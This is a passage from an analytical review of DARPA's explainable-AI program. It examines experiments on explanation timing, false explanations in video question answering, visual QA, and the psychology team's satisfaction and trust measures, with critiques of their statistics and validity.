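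This proposal changes the goal of the explanations. The study measured whether people could learn to choose by themselves. In the arrangement the preprint describes, the explanations would help users decide when to trust the system's decision. That is closer to DARPA's idea of appropriate trust, but a person could use such a system for years without learning to judge a mission alone.

This also makes the effect of the explanations hard to measure. Suppose the AI recommends the better drone in 80 missions out of 100, while people choosing alone pick it in 60. A user who accepts every recommendation will improve from 60 to 80 without reading any explanation. To show that the explanations help, researchers would need another group that gets the same recommendations without explanations.

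The team proposed this arrangement but did not report a test of it. The preprint describes what users "would receive" before a decision, and the published abstract attributes the idea to "subsequent reflection". The paper went through three rounds of revision, one of them major, and appeared on December 23, 2021, after the program had ended. The *COGLE (Common Ground Learning and Explanation)* page on Mark Stefik's website lists no later study, though the list is incomplete, since it omits the paper by Mitsopoulos and colleagues.

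In real use, every available drone might lack some skill that a mission requires, as in the version of the invented mission with trees but no pass. Even a perfect explanation would then only help the user choose between two failures. Stefik and colleagues built a proof of concept that automatically combined knowledge from several imperfect AIs and found solutions that none of them had found alone. In the invented case, it might combine A's route over the ridge with B's low release, which would be more useful than any explanation of the two original plans.

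### Later experiments on timing

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest later test. The researchers analyzed the answers of 628 people who tried to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters, such as Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Participants did five cases alone, then 14 with some form of help, then five more alone. The simulated AI was right about 71% of the time, compared with about 30% for unaided people in earlier trials.

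Some participants saw an explanation that compared the AI's choice with an alternative. For Natalie, the AI recommended pilates because it does more for flexibility, though the explanation noted that resistance training may build more muscle. For one group, which saw the comparison before deciding, the alternative was the exercise that a model predicted most people would choose. Another group made an initial choice and then saw the AI's suggestion compared with that choice. The table shows how often people were right in the last five cases, adjusted for their scores in the first five.

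| Help during the 14 cases | Correct afterward |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| AI's choice, with reasons for that choice only | 39% |
| Comparison with a random alternative | 41% |
| Comparison with the person's own choice, after it | 43% |
| Comparison with a predicted choice, before deciding | 47% |

The two groups that saw the comparison at different times did not differ significantly in what they learned, or in how accurately they decided while they had help. The people who saw it first felt more competent, more in control and more connected to the AI. If the same held for drone missions, showing the explanations earlier would make COGLE more pleasant to use without making its users better at choosing.

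The experiment doesn't isolate timing, though. A comparison with a person's own choice addresses that person's actual mistake, which might be more instructive than a comparison based on a guess about what most people think. People who had already chosen the same exercise as the AI saw only reasons in favor of it, with no comparison. These differences could have hidden an advantage of one timing. The "after" group also got its explanation after an initial decision, whereas COGLE's explanations followed the choice they were about.

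The results are still relevant to PARC's diagnosis. People who saw explanations after an initial choice learned significantly more than people with no AI, so explanations can teach even when they come late. A lack of comparison can't explain COGLE's small effect, because its "what" explanations already compared the two drones. The difference between the tasks fits the team's argument about difficulty. Buçinca and colleagues scored each exercise by adding up marks for intensity, goals and preferences, so a lesson about flexibility from Natalie's case applies to other people who want to be flexible, while a lesson about one mountain pass in COGLE may not apply to the next mission.

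The main risk in the joint decisions that PARC proposed is that people will copy the AI. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports that people decided more accurately when they had an AI's prediction, with or without an explanation. Adding the explanation didn't meaningfully increase the time they took, so they probably didn't study it closely.

Asking people to decide first may reduce the copying. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues summarize three earlier experiments on this in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025). Green and Chen found that people made better final decisions when they chose before seeing the AI's advice. Fogliato and others found that people who chose first agreed with the AI less often. Buçinca and others found in 2021 that such designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, though participants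 liked them less. All three experiments concern the timing of the advice as a whole, so they can't show when an explanation works best. They suggest that a drone user should pick a drone first, then see the recommendation and the reasons, and still be able to change the choice before takeoff.

Spillner and colleagues used this arrangement themselves when they asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants were right 65.5% of the time at first and 72.3% after seeing the AI's suggestion, close to the AI's own 73%. One of the four groups saw no explanations, so the overall gain can't be credited to the explanations.

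The researchers had also hidden an instruction in one explanation telling readers to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. In every one of those cases, the AI had agreed with the person's first choice. Across the whole study, people spent about 46% less time on their second decision when the AI agreed with them than when it disagreed. A drone user would probably also read the reasons mainly when the system recommended the other drone. If the user and the AI had overlooked the same trees, the user might only glance at the highlighted map.

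## The video and question-answering teams: when explanations mislead

PARC's users chose a drone before they could see how the flight turned out. An answer about whether a cook in a video cut a carrot is easier to check, because anyone can watch the video, so an explanation mainly has to show people where to look. The UT Dallas team, working with the University of Florida, tested what happens when an explanation points to the wrong place, and when people have already formed an opinion of the system. Raytheon BBN's team, which worked on questions about photographs, got so little benefit from showing explanations that it looked for another use for them.

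### How the video system answers

Roy and colleagues used a public collection of kitchen videos in which every frame has labels for an action, an object and a location, such as "cut, carrot, cutting board." Their system finds the labels in two stages. A deep network first examines each frame separately. Its guesses then go to a probability model called a dynamic cutset network, which has learned what mistakes the deep network tends to make and how activities usually continue from one frame to the next:

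P(y₁, …, yₙ | x₁, …, xₙ) = P(y₁ | x₁) × P(y₂ | x₂, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | xₙ, yₙ₋₁)

xᵢ stands for the deep network's labels for frame i, and yᵢ for the true labels. If the deep network labels 50 frames "carrot" and then one "orange", the probability model will likely treat "orange" as a mistake.

The software groups neighboring frames that share the same most likely activity into a segment. When someone asks whether the cook cut a carrot on a cutting board, it looks for a segment that matches all three labels. If it finds one, it answers "yes" and marks the segment under the video. Otherwise it answers "no" and marks partial matches, such as a carrot cut on a plate. For each segment, the user also sees the three most likely activities and a probability for each label.

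Unlike the sentence about the woodpecker, this explanation shows what the answer was based on, because both come from the same labels. It doesn't show why the deep network labeled something a carrot. With the added layer, the full system got three labels right 81.7% of the time, compared with 79.2% for the deep network alone. But the training and test frames came from the same 17 videos, so these figures don't show how well the system would do in another kitchen.

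### False explanations

For *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), Nourani, Roy and colleagues recruited 160 people on Mechanical Turk and divided them into four groups of 40. Everyone answered 20 yes-or-no questions about four cooking videos, which they could watch as much as they liked. One group worked without the AI, and another saw its answers. A third saw the answers with their explanations, and the last saw the same answers with false explanations taken from other questions. The AI was right on 16 of the 20 questions, and participants learned the correct answer after each one.

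People with true explanations made significantly fewer errors than any other group. People who saw only the AI's answers didn't do significantly better than people who had no AI. People with false explanations made the most errors, significantly more than people who saw only the answers, and more than people who had no AI.

The false explanations did harm by making people reject correct answers. Nourani and colleagues think these participants lost trust in the AI. That is plausible, since an earlier experiment by Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated a simulated image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. But people in the video experiment may have looked in the wrong place. Someone who goes to a marked segment and sees a cook washing a plate may conclude that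 nobody cut a carrot. The groups' estimates of the AI's accuracy did not differ significantly, which fits this account at least as well as a loss of trust.

In their review for the journal issue, Roy and colleagues describe the experiment as a comparison of 80 people, half with explanations and half without. They refer readers to the full paper but leave out the other two groups, including the one that explanations harmed. A reader of the review alone would learn only that explanations made people faster, more accurate and more likely to agree with the system.

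Roy and colleagues also argue that the higher agreement wasn't blind trust, because people made fewer errors as well. This doesn't follow, because a user can err by rejecting a right answer or by accepting a wrong one, and an explanation can reduce total errors while making the second kind more common. The table shows this with invented results for 20 questions, 16 of which the AI answers correctly.

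| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Agreement | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 12 of 16 | 2 of 4 | 70% | 6 |
| Explanation that exposes mistakes | 16 of 16 | 1 of 4 | 85% | 1 |
| Explanation that only persuades | 16 of 16 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 4 |

The persuasive explanation reduces the errors from six to four even though the user now accepts every answer. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to report agreement separately for right and wrong answers. Neither the review nor the full paper gives this breakdown, although the data must contain it. Roy and colleagues do acknowledge that they didn't design the study to examine blind trust.

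### First impressions

A second experiment gave people more freedom. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) asked students to check whether a restaurant's staff had followed rules such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards". The students searched for activities, and the system sorted 30 videos into those that matched and those that didn't. Four of the rules involved things the system recognized reliably, such as carrots, and another four involved things it often got wrong, such as pineapples.

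The researchers analyzed results from 110 students, of whom 57 saw the system's strengths first and 53 saw its weaknesses first. About half of each group saw explanations. Students who saw the strengths first made significantly more mistakes about the rules, though the order accounted for only about 6% of the variation in mistakes. The researchers attribute the difference to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output because it has come to seem reliable. Students who saw the weaknesses first underestimated how well the system recognized the things it was good at. Explanations made no significant difference to either result.

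The explanations made people more confident in their predictions about the system without making those predictions more accurate. At the end, participants looked at 12 video frames and predicted whether the system would match each one to a given search. Those who had seen explanations were right 59.9% of the time, and those who hadn't were right 60.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The increase in confidence was significant, and it was clearest among participants who had seen the system's weaknesses first and had good reason to be cautious.

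People with explanations also ran fewer searches per rule, without making significantly more mistakes. In *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022) suggest, only as a hypothesis, that explanations made people more efficient. People may equally have stopped checking sooner because they felt sure.

From these experiments, Roy and colleagues conclude that detailed explanations help when a system is accurate and the task fairly easy, but make people overestimate an inaccurate system. Neither experiment compared a more accurate system with a less accurate one, so the claim about inaccurate systems is untested. Roy and colleagues also write that explanations of an accurate system bring people's estimates of its accuracy closer to the truth, although those estimates did not differ significantly in the first experiment.

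The conclusion about easy tasks seems to contradict Turek's lesson that the task must be hard enough, but the two may involve different kinds of difficulty. The questions about carrots were easy to understand but slow to check without a marked segment, so an explanation could save people a lot of work. In the restaurant task, people had to combine the results of several searches, and a marked segment helped with only a small part of that.

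### Little gain from displayed explanations

Raytheon BBN's team chose visual question answering for its project, EQUAS (Explainable QUestion Answering System). In this task, people ask about a photograph in ordinary language, for example "What color is the umbrella?" Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, had already found reasons to doubt the value of explanations for this task. DARPA was among their funders, and Devi Parikh, one of the paper's co-authors, later co-wrote the EQUAS review.

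Their 280 participants each saw 100 pictures paired with the same question. Some predicted whether the AI would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. The researchers tried three explanations: a chart of the AI's confidence in its top five answers, a map of the words and image regions it gave most weight to, and a saliency map. The last 50 pictures were the test, and after each of the first 50, the researchers told some participants what the AI had done.

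Feedback raised the share of correct predictions from 62.7% to 75.8% when people predicted whether the AI would succeed or fail, and from 21.3% to 51.1% when they predicted its exact answer. People noticed, for instance, that the AI tended to answer "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed. None of the explanations made a significant difference, with or without feedback. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the task themselves, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

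Ferguson and colleagues are somewhat more positive in their review. They write that simple explanations helped people estimate how competent a system was, and helped slightly in predicting whether it would get a particular question right. They also say the review shows that saliency maps help people predict competence, but none of the seven subprojects it covers tested this.

One subproject tried explaining a system's general behavior. The researchers explored its results and wrote four rules by hand, an idea they credit to Gary Klein of the psychology team:

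1. The system is almost always right if the answer is a sport, an animal or a location.
2. It is almost always wrong if it has to read letters or numbers.
3. It usually gets "how many" questions right if the answer is two, or sometimes one, and is usually wrong otherwise.
4. In all other cases, people should use their judgment, knowing that the system is right slightly more often than wrong.

People who saw the rules correctly predicted whether the system would succeed 63.9% of the time, compared with 61.4% for people who didn't. The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to one more correct prediction in every 40. The rules were about as clear as an explanation can be, since people who had studied the system wrote them in plain English. Everyone learned after each prediction whether it was right, so people who weren't shown the rules could work out some of them.

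The most encouraging figures come from a study that used explanations to teach people to identify birds. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* describes a method for explaining why a classifier chose one species over another. The method finds a small patch in each of two photographs such that swapping the patches would push the classifier's answer toward the other species. The patches show a learner which features to compare. People who saw them after a mistake later identified 78.8% of birds correctly, compared with 74.3% for people who saw saliency maps and 71.1% for people who learned only that they had been wrong.

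Ferguson and colleagues conclude that the patches were more effective than either alternative. But the original paper, *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), puts the advantage over no explanation at a confidence level of 87%, short of the usual 95%, and the advantage over saliency maps at only 51%, and it calls for further study. Ferguson and colleagues also describe the learners as lay people, but the 26 participants behind these figures were graduate students in machine learning. The study measured what people learned about birds, so even a clear result would not have shown that they knew when to trust the classifier.

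### From displaying explanations to editing them

In their preprint's abstract, Ferguson and colleagues write that many other teams in the program "were getting better results when users interacted with explanations", and that this motivated their change of direction. The published abstract omits this and presents the idea as coming from the team's own experiments.

The team's new proposal was to let users change an explanation and have the system change its behavior to match, much as Berkeley's car responds to advice. For example, a system might show its plan and its reasons, and a user who disagreed with a reason could edit it. The team hoped this would help people and systems build a shared understanding, as PARC had hoped with its common ground.

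An experiment on indoor navigation tested a simple form of this. An AI received written directions through a building, and people picked the route they thought best from its top five. On a scale where 100 means following the directions perfectly, the AI's own choices scored 60.2 and people's choices scored 69.0. Always picking the best of the five would have scored 84.6, so people achieved about a third of the possible improvement. Ferguson and colleagues also give the gain as 9.2% and as 13%, neither of which matches the scores. The result shows that people can improve on the AI's choice when they see its options. It is weaker evidence about explanations, because the routes came with no reasons.

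Another experiment let people correct a system directly. The system had to learn to recognize a new type of aircraft from a single photograph. It offered five features, and the user chose one that the system would then treat as strong evidence against that type. People made the right choice 38% of the time, well above the 20% expected from guessing. But their wrong choices did so much damage that the system's average score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by only 0.006.

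This is a serious difficulty for the whole approach, because a user who misunderstands an explanation and edits the system accordingly may harm its later answers as well as a single decision. Ferguson and colleagues observed that people given more freedom developed an "imperfect mental model" of the system and tried to improve the system based on that model. People who already knew something about the system appeared to do better.

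The team nevertheless writes that the usefulness of explanations "rises considerably" when users can interact with them. It describes both the navigation and the aircraft work as early-stage, and neither compared an explanation that people could edit with a view-only version of the same explanation. The experiments therefore don't establish that interaction is the better approach, though it may well be.

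### Reliance on wrong answers

An explanation builds appropriate trust only if it looks less convincing when the answer is wrong, and there is no guarantee that it will. In one EQUAS subproject, the software searched past examples for the explanations that best supported each of its leading answers to a question, so it could offer reasons for wrong answers as well as right ones. It then scored how well the reasons fit the picture, which raised the accuracy of two question-answering systems by 4.5 and 1.2 percentage points. A user who sees only one answer and the best reasons for it can't compare them with the reasons for other answers.

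Experiments have shown that explanations can lead people to rely too much on a system. Nourani and colleagues cite one by Bussone and others, in which fuller explanations from software that helps clinicians make decisions increased trust but also led to over-reliance. In another they cite, by Schaffer and others, explanations led people who knew the task well to accept the system's advice too readily, so expertise may offer less protection than a designer would expect.

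Ferguson and colleagues suggest that suitable explanations build trust because they make users feel that the system is "taking responsibility" for being understood, as people do in conversation. If so, part of the trust comes from the act of explaining, and a system that gives fluent reasons for a wrong answer could earn that part too.

The harm from persuasive explanations depends on how often the system is wrong. In the invented example, the persuasive explanation reduced errors from six to four because the AI was right on 16 of 20 questions. Suppose the AI is right on only eight, and the same user still accepts three-quarters of its right answers and half of its wrong ones without explanations. The user then makes eight errors, but would make 12 if explanations persuaded them to accept every answer. DARPA's intelligence analyst, whose software often raises false alarms, is closer to this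 second case than to the kitchen experiment.

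## The psychology team: measuring whether people understand

The restaurant experiment at UT Dallas showed that explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. The researchers found this only because they tested people's predictions as well as asking how confident they were. The program's psychology team (Robert Hoffman, Shane Mueller, Gary Klein and William Clancey) wrote the guidance on what such experiments should measure and how.

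### The promised model of explanation

On his website, Clancey describes the group's task as developing psychological models of explanation and presenting them to AI researchers. DARPA had originally also asked for software that could predict how well an explanation would work.

The team began by reviewing existing research. *Conceptual Model and Measurement Issues for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, 2019) reports a review of 591 works and then 152 more, from fields as far apart as classical philosophy and developmental psychology. In the team's resulting model, drawn as a diagram, a new user gets some instruction and forms a first mental model of the system. Explanations then improve that mental model, which leads to better performance and appropriate trust.

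The diagram shows an experimenter what to measure at each step, but a designer can't use it to predict whether a saliency map or a sentence will help more, or by how much. Clancey's list of his publications for the program includes a later model of explaining as exploration, but no title that refers to predictive software. The team therefore seems to have met only the weaker goal in DARPA's 2019 schedule, a "theoretical" model.

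The team also became dissatisfied with the diagram. Its paper *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) calls the diagram "deficient" as a psychological model. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023), which Hoffman directed, calls a similar sequence "spoon feeding" because it leaves out the user's own effort. The team later thought that people make up a story about how a system works, compare it with what they see and revise it. Whether a statement explains anything depends on what the listener already knows and wants to do.

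### Six things to measure

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, turned the diagram into a set of measures. The first is the goodness of the explanation, which researchers judge before any user sees it. Researchers who didn't build the system answer seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the explanation is sufficiently detailed. This is quick and can catch obvious faults. However, XAITK's *Explanation Goodness Checklist* says that a good explanation must be accurate about the thing it explains, and none of the seven questions covers that, so the false explanations in the UT Dallas kitchen experiment might have passed. XAITK also notes that data on the checklist's reliability would be valuable.

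Satisfaction is the user's own judgment after working with the system. Users rate statements such as "This explanation of how the tool works has sufficient detail" on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5. *Measures for explainable AI* warns that a person can feel satisfied when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed. The statements are also nearly the same as the questions on the goodness checklist, so good results on both show that experts and users like an explanation, but they are weaker evidence than results from two independent tests.

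To study a user's mental model, researchers have to get the user to reveal it. In a prediction task, the user sees a new case, predicts what the AI will do, states how confident they are and gives a reason. In a "glitch detector" task, the user looks for planted mistakes in an explanation, much as Oregon State's participants looked for flaws in a search tree. In a third method, ShadowBox Lite, the user sees a question such as "How does a car's cruise control work?" and a proposed answer. The user lists what is right and wrong with the answer, then compares the list with an expert's.

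Researchers can score users' accounts of how a system works by breaking them into simple statements. Hoffman and colleagues find six in an expert's explanation of cruise control, including that a magnet is mounted on the drive shaft. A user who mentions three of the six has an account that is 50% complete. But users get no credit in this score for a sensible objection. In the paper's example, the participant doubts that cruise control detects the engine's speed. The doubt is reasonable, since a deliberately bad explanation in the same paper describes cruise control as trying to hold the engine speed constant.

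Different methods can also give different answers about the same person. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study by St-Cyr and Burns in which people who drew better diagrams of a system didn't predict it better. They also cite one by Berry and Broadbent in which people ran a simulated industrial process well although their understanding of it was limited and even incorrect. The team therefore recommends using at least two methods. Because the answers take a long time to analyze, the team suggests that 10 to 12 participants may be enough for this part of an experiment.

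Curiosity is the least familiar item in the scheme. Whenever users ask for an explanation, they tick their reasons on a list of six, such as "I want to understand what the AI will do next". Designers can use the answers to decide what to explain. Hoffman and colleagues point out that a bad explanation can suppress curiosity by giving people too much detail or making it hard to ask anything. They suggest measuring a person's curiosity by the number of ticks, but a user who ticks few reasons may have understood almost everything or may have given up.

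The trust scale has eight statements, which users again rate from 1 to 5. One of them is "I can count on it to be correct all the time." Someone who trusts a system appropriately should disagree with that, because every system makes mistakes. A higher total therefore means more trust, but it doesn't measure whether the trust is deserved. To measure that, researchers need separate counts of the right and wrong answers that users accepted, which were missing from the UT Dallas kitchen study.

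Hoffman and colleagues also recommended asking users about trust repeatedly during an experiment. They describe a user who comes to trust an image classifier and then sees it make a mistake that no human would make. The user may then doubt all of its answers, including the many that are right. A questionnaire given only at the end would record that doubt but not the earlier trust.

The last measure is how well the person and the AI do their job together. Researchers can count correct decisions or the cases a user works through before reaching a set standard. They can then repeat the test with the explanations disabled, to separate the effect of the explanations from that of the AI's answers.

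Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the most powerful test may be whether people are willing to adopt the system. But they concede that many users may adopt a system because a shallow explanation satisfies them, so this test can fail the same way the satisfaction scale can.

None of the six measures has a passing mark. Hoffman and colleagues compare two surgeons who each succeed in 90% of operations. That would be a poor record in carpal tunnel surgery but close to miraculous in spinal surgery. Someone who knows the job has to decide how well a user must understand the system, and the psychologists couldn't decide that for DARPA.

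### More satisfied and no more accurate

A hypothetical experiment shows how the measures can diverge. It uses the classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow. One group of users sees only "Wolf, 94% sure." A second group also sees a false explanation, "because of the pointed ears and long muzzle."

Both groups fill in the 2023 satisfaction scale, which has seven statements. A typical person in the first group gives ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, for a total of 18. A typical person in the second gives 4, 5, 4, 4, 3, 4 and 4, for a total of 28. Everyone then predicts how the classifier will label ten new photographs. Six are ordinary, with wolves in snow and huskies on grass. The other four show huskies in snow and wolves on grass. Both people assume the classifier recognizes the animal, so they predict "wolf" for every wolf and "husky" for every husky.

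| | Answer only | Answer with false reason |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 7 to 35 | 18 | 28 |
| Ordinary photographs predicted correctly | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Unusual photographs predicted correctly | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| All predictions | 60% | 60% |

Satisfaction has risen by ten points, but accuracy hasn't changed. The result also depends on which photographs the researchers chose. With ten ordinary ones, both people would have scored 100% and appeared to understand the classifier perfectly. This is why Hoffman and colleagues say researchers need a clear rationale for choosing the cases in a prediction task.

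The reasons people give provide information that the score doesn't. Someone in the first group might write "I just guessed," while someone in the second might write "It checks the ears." The second person is worse off because they now hold a specific false belief and will probably be more confident than the first.

### How well the team tested its scales

Hoffman and colleagues put most of their effort into the satisfaction scale. They showed a draft of nine statements to 35 people at a DARPA meeting of XAI researchers. Each person marked every statement as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary for measuring satisfaction. The researchers converted the votes to a score between −1 and +1:

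score = (n − N/2) ÷ (N/2)

N is the number of raters and n is the number who chose "essential" or "useful". The average score was 0.60 among computer scientists, which means that on average 80% of them voted for a statement. Among people with doctorates it was 0.43, or about 71%. Hoffman and colleagues cite 0.50 as the minimum but accept 0.43 because they had a fairly large number of raters. They also made the test easier to pass by counting "useful but not essential" as a vote in favor.

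Only three of the raters identified themselves as psychologists. Many of the others were presumably building the systems whose explanations the scale would be used to judge, and none took part as a user. Their votes show that XAI researchers found the statements sensible. The team dropped one statement, about irrelevant details, that many raters found confusing, which left eight. The scale had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, which means that its items correlate well with one another, but a set of questions about how much people liked an explanation could have an equally high alpha.

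The team then checked whether the scale's scores distinguished good explanations from bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers from Hoffman's institute rated explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone directions. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30, but with so few people the difference fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p < 0.08). The test should have been easy, because the researchers had written the bad explanations to be sparse and partly wrong.

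The printed figures also have two problems. The test statistic, F = 0.455, doesn't match the p-value, but 4.55 would, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place. The figures also include scores above 40, the maximum for eight statements rated from 1 to 5, so the volunteers must have used a longer form or a different scoring system than the paper describes. Hoffman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the results "show that the ES [explanation satisfaction] scale is valid."

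The psychology team did not test the trust scale. They argued that it must be reliable because most of its statements resemble those in older scales that other researchers had tested, and that they could "safely assume" its content was valid. Drawing on tested scales is a reasonable way to choose questions for a first experiment, but changing the wording or combining items from several scales can change how people respond.

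*Measures for explainable AI*, the 2023 journal version, is more cautious. It leaves out the ratings from the DARPA meeting and the experiment with eight volunteers, and says the team had evaluated its measures only in "small-scale, targeted studies". It adds that research to establish the validity of XAI scales would still be valuable. When it was published, the program had been over for more than a year, and some of its teams had used the measures in their own evaluations.

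The 2018 version of the satisfaction scale included a statement that the explanation "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the tool. It was the scale's only statement about appropriate trust, and the 2023 version omits it without a stated reason. The omission may be harmless, since people's belief that they know when to trust a system is weak evidence that they do. But a team that uses the newer scale no longer asks its users about appropriate trust, which is what DARPA most wanted to achieve.

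The team's position changed most on the link between understanding and performance. In 2018 Hoffman and colleagues called the idea that a measure of performance is also a measure of the user's mental model a primary hypothesis, though they warned against taking it for granted. In 2023 the team described it as an assumption that some XAI researchers had made and that should be tested. They suggested comparing the mental models of the best and worst performers with each other and with an expert's.

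### A scorecard for explanations

Early in the program, Klein and Mueller created a different kind of scale, which grades an explanation by how much it helps people work out for themselves what the system is doing. The team calls this self-explanation. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* gives the revised version. The examples here apply it to the wolf and husky classifier.

| Level | What the system provides | Example |
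|---|---|---|
| 1. Surface features | what the AI looked at | a map that highlights the snow |
| 2. Successes | cases it got right | wolves it labeled correctly |
| 3. Failures | cases it got wrong | a husky in snow that it labeled "wolf" |
| 4. AI reasoning | how it decides | "A white background counts toward wolf" |
| 5. Diagnosis of failures | why it went wrong | "I mislabeled this husky because of the snow" |
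| 6. Exploration | a way to see what would change the answer | the user erases the snow and the answer changes |
| 7. Interactive adaptation | a way for user and system to correct each other | the user marks the snow as irrelevant, and the system changes its model and its explanations |

A system gets the highest level that any part of its explanation reaches. It doesn't need to have all the levels below.

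When the team first applied the scale to DARPA's own eleven systems, five offered nothing above Level 1. For the later study, the researchers searched for work on explainable AI and found 165 articles. They kept the 33 that described a working system and showed explanations it had produced. One article described two systems, so they had 34 systems to score.

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
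| Number of systems | 9 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 2 |

According to the abstract, many systems still gave low-level explanations, and 20 of the 34 did score 4 or below. But the results were mixed, since Level 6 was the most common score and 14 systems reached one of the top two levels. The paper's conclusion gives 11 instead of 14, which doesn't match its own list.

Oregon State's 4-Towers agent, with its reward bars and saliency maps, scored 3 because viewers could see it fail. Berkeley's advisable car scored 4. It missed Level 7 because a passenger's advice changes how it drives but not how it explains itself.

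Some of the high scores are generous. One system shows people who were refused a loan what income would have got them accepted. It scored 6, for exploration, although users may only be able to read the sentence it gives them. Another scored 6 even though the researchers noted that the software chose the "what if" questions and users could not ask their own.

Two raters scoring the systems separately agreed on only about half of them. They discussed their differences, a third rater joined, and the group rewrote the definitions of several levels before reaching 100% agreement. This is a normal way to develop a scale, but the final figure doesn't show that a new group of raters would agree. The sample is also loosely defined. The search was for work from 2019 to 2021, but more than a third of the entries have other dates.

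The scorecard's greatest weakness is that nobody has shown that people understand a Level 6 system better than a Level 2 system. The paper lists this as a question for future research. Raytheon BBN's aircraft experiment, in which users' mistaken corrections canceled out nearly all the benefit, gives some reason to doubt the scale's highest levels. A designer can use the scorecard to think of things to add to an interface, but would still have to test whether they help.

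### Lessons from tutoring software

Clancey had worked on this problem forty years earlier. In remarks to a National Academies panel, Clancey (2019) recalled that designers of expert systems in the 1970s treated explanation as an obvious requirement. MYCIN, a medical program, could show its users how it had reached a conclusion, why it was requesting particular information about a patient and why it had not reached another conclusion. Its developers used these explanations every day to find and fix errors. In Clancey's view, the popular programs of 2019 were primitive by comparison. Apple's Maps could recommend a new route but couldn't show afterward how much time the change had saved, so its users had no way to know whether to trust the next recommendation.

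Researchers later built intelligent tutoring systems, which teach a subject and adapt to what each student seems to know. Clancey and Hoffman argue in *Methods and Standards for Research on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that researchers had already learned a great deal about explanation from this work, and had found many of the difficulties that XAI researchers were now facing. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* summarizes the main findings. A good tutor gets students to compare cases, helps them connect scattered facts into general ideas, and has them reflect on their work. To do this, the software needs separate models of the subject, the task, the student's current beliefs and itself.

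Most of the explanations in DARPA's program were generated without a model of what the user believed. A user who thinks the classifier recognizes ears gets the same saliency map as one who has already noticed that it relies on snow. A tutor would first find out what the user believed, perhaps by asking for a prediction, and then show a husky in snow to the user who thought the classifier recognized ears.

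The first Oregon State study and the PARC study support much of this argument. In both, people saw one explanation after another and learned little they could apply to the next case. A tutoring researcher might have predicted this and could have suggested exercises that compared carefully chosen cases.

But the comparison with tutoring has limits. People who write software to teach physics know physics and can look up the right answer to every exercise, but no textbook explains what a particular neural network has learned. MYCIN's developers could trace its conclusions through data and inferences that a person could read, whereas Charles River's researchers had to run experiments to learn what their Amidar agent relied on. Tutoring research can help designers teach people about a system only once someone understands it.

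Clancey's broader criticism is that the program built models in its first phase before asking what people would be doing when they needed an explanation. A pilot with a few seconds to act needs a different explanation from a planner with several weeks. He argues that designers should study and simulate the whole job, including the other people involved, and treat explanation as part of that design. He added that he did not mean to criticize DARPA's projects, but his point is serious for a program whose teams chose many of their own tasks.

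### Can understanding be measured apart from a task?

Every method in the team's scheme for revealing a mental model requires the person to do a task, whether predicting, drawing, finding mistakes or talking. So in practice, researchers can't measure understanding without a task, and their choice of task can decide the result. At Oregon State, for example, explanations improved people's written accounts but not their predictions.

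*Measures for explainable AI* doubts that prediction can stand in for a mental model, despite the appeal of a clear score. A person who can always predict what the AI will say may not need the AI. People can also predict well for the wrong reason, as did the users in the invented experiment who got every ordinary photograph right.

Even on a single task, whether a result is significant can depend on how performance is measured. In their 2025 experiment on Social Security, Shymanski and colleagues scored people's test choices by how many years they were off and by how much bonus pay they earned. The bonus for each choice fell by a quarter for every year of error, so a choice that was off by four years or more earned nothing. People who had read useful explanations earned significantly more than people who had read none (p = 0.036), but their advantage in years of error was not significant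 (p = 0.073).

For example, one participant might choose the best age in one case and be off by eight years in another, while a second is off by four years both times. Both have an average error of four years, but the first earns half the possible bonus and the second earns nothing. Both scores are valid, but they measure different things, so reporting only one would give a misleadingly simple account of whether the explanations helped.

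In the same experiment, which found that empty and useful explanations pleased people equally, Shymanski and colleagues asked separately whether people had enjoyed and been satisfied with the software, and whether its explanations had helped them. Enjoyment and satisfaction were almost unrelated to people's errors on the test (a correlation of −0.07), but people who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to make fewer errors (a moderate correlation of −0.32). However, people who had read useful explanations didn't rate them as significantly more helpful than people who had read empty ones rated theirs, so these ratings could not reliably identify the better explanation either.

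Shymanski and colleagues didn't test the DARPA team's scale directly. They wrote their own, shorter questions, which focused more narrowly on the feeling of satisfaction, and statements about accuracy or usefulness might have done better. Their test also measured whether people had learned to choose a retirement age. Someone could master that without being able to predict when the software would make a mistake, which DARPA's users needed to know.

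The 2026 experiment by Baer and colleagues came closer to meeting that need, because people had to predict the AI's answers. Here too, many people given poor explanations thought they understood the AI but could barely predict its answers. Together, the two experiments give good reason to doubt any claim of understanding based only on a questionnaire, including some claims in the program's own assessments.

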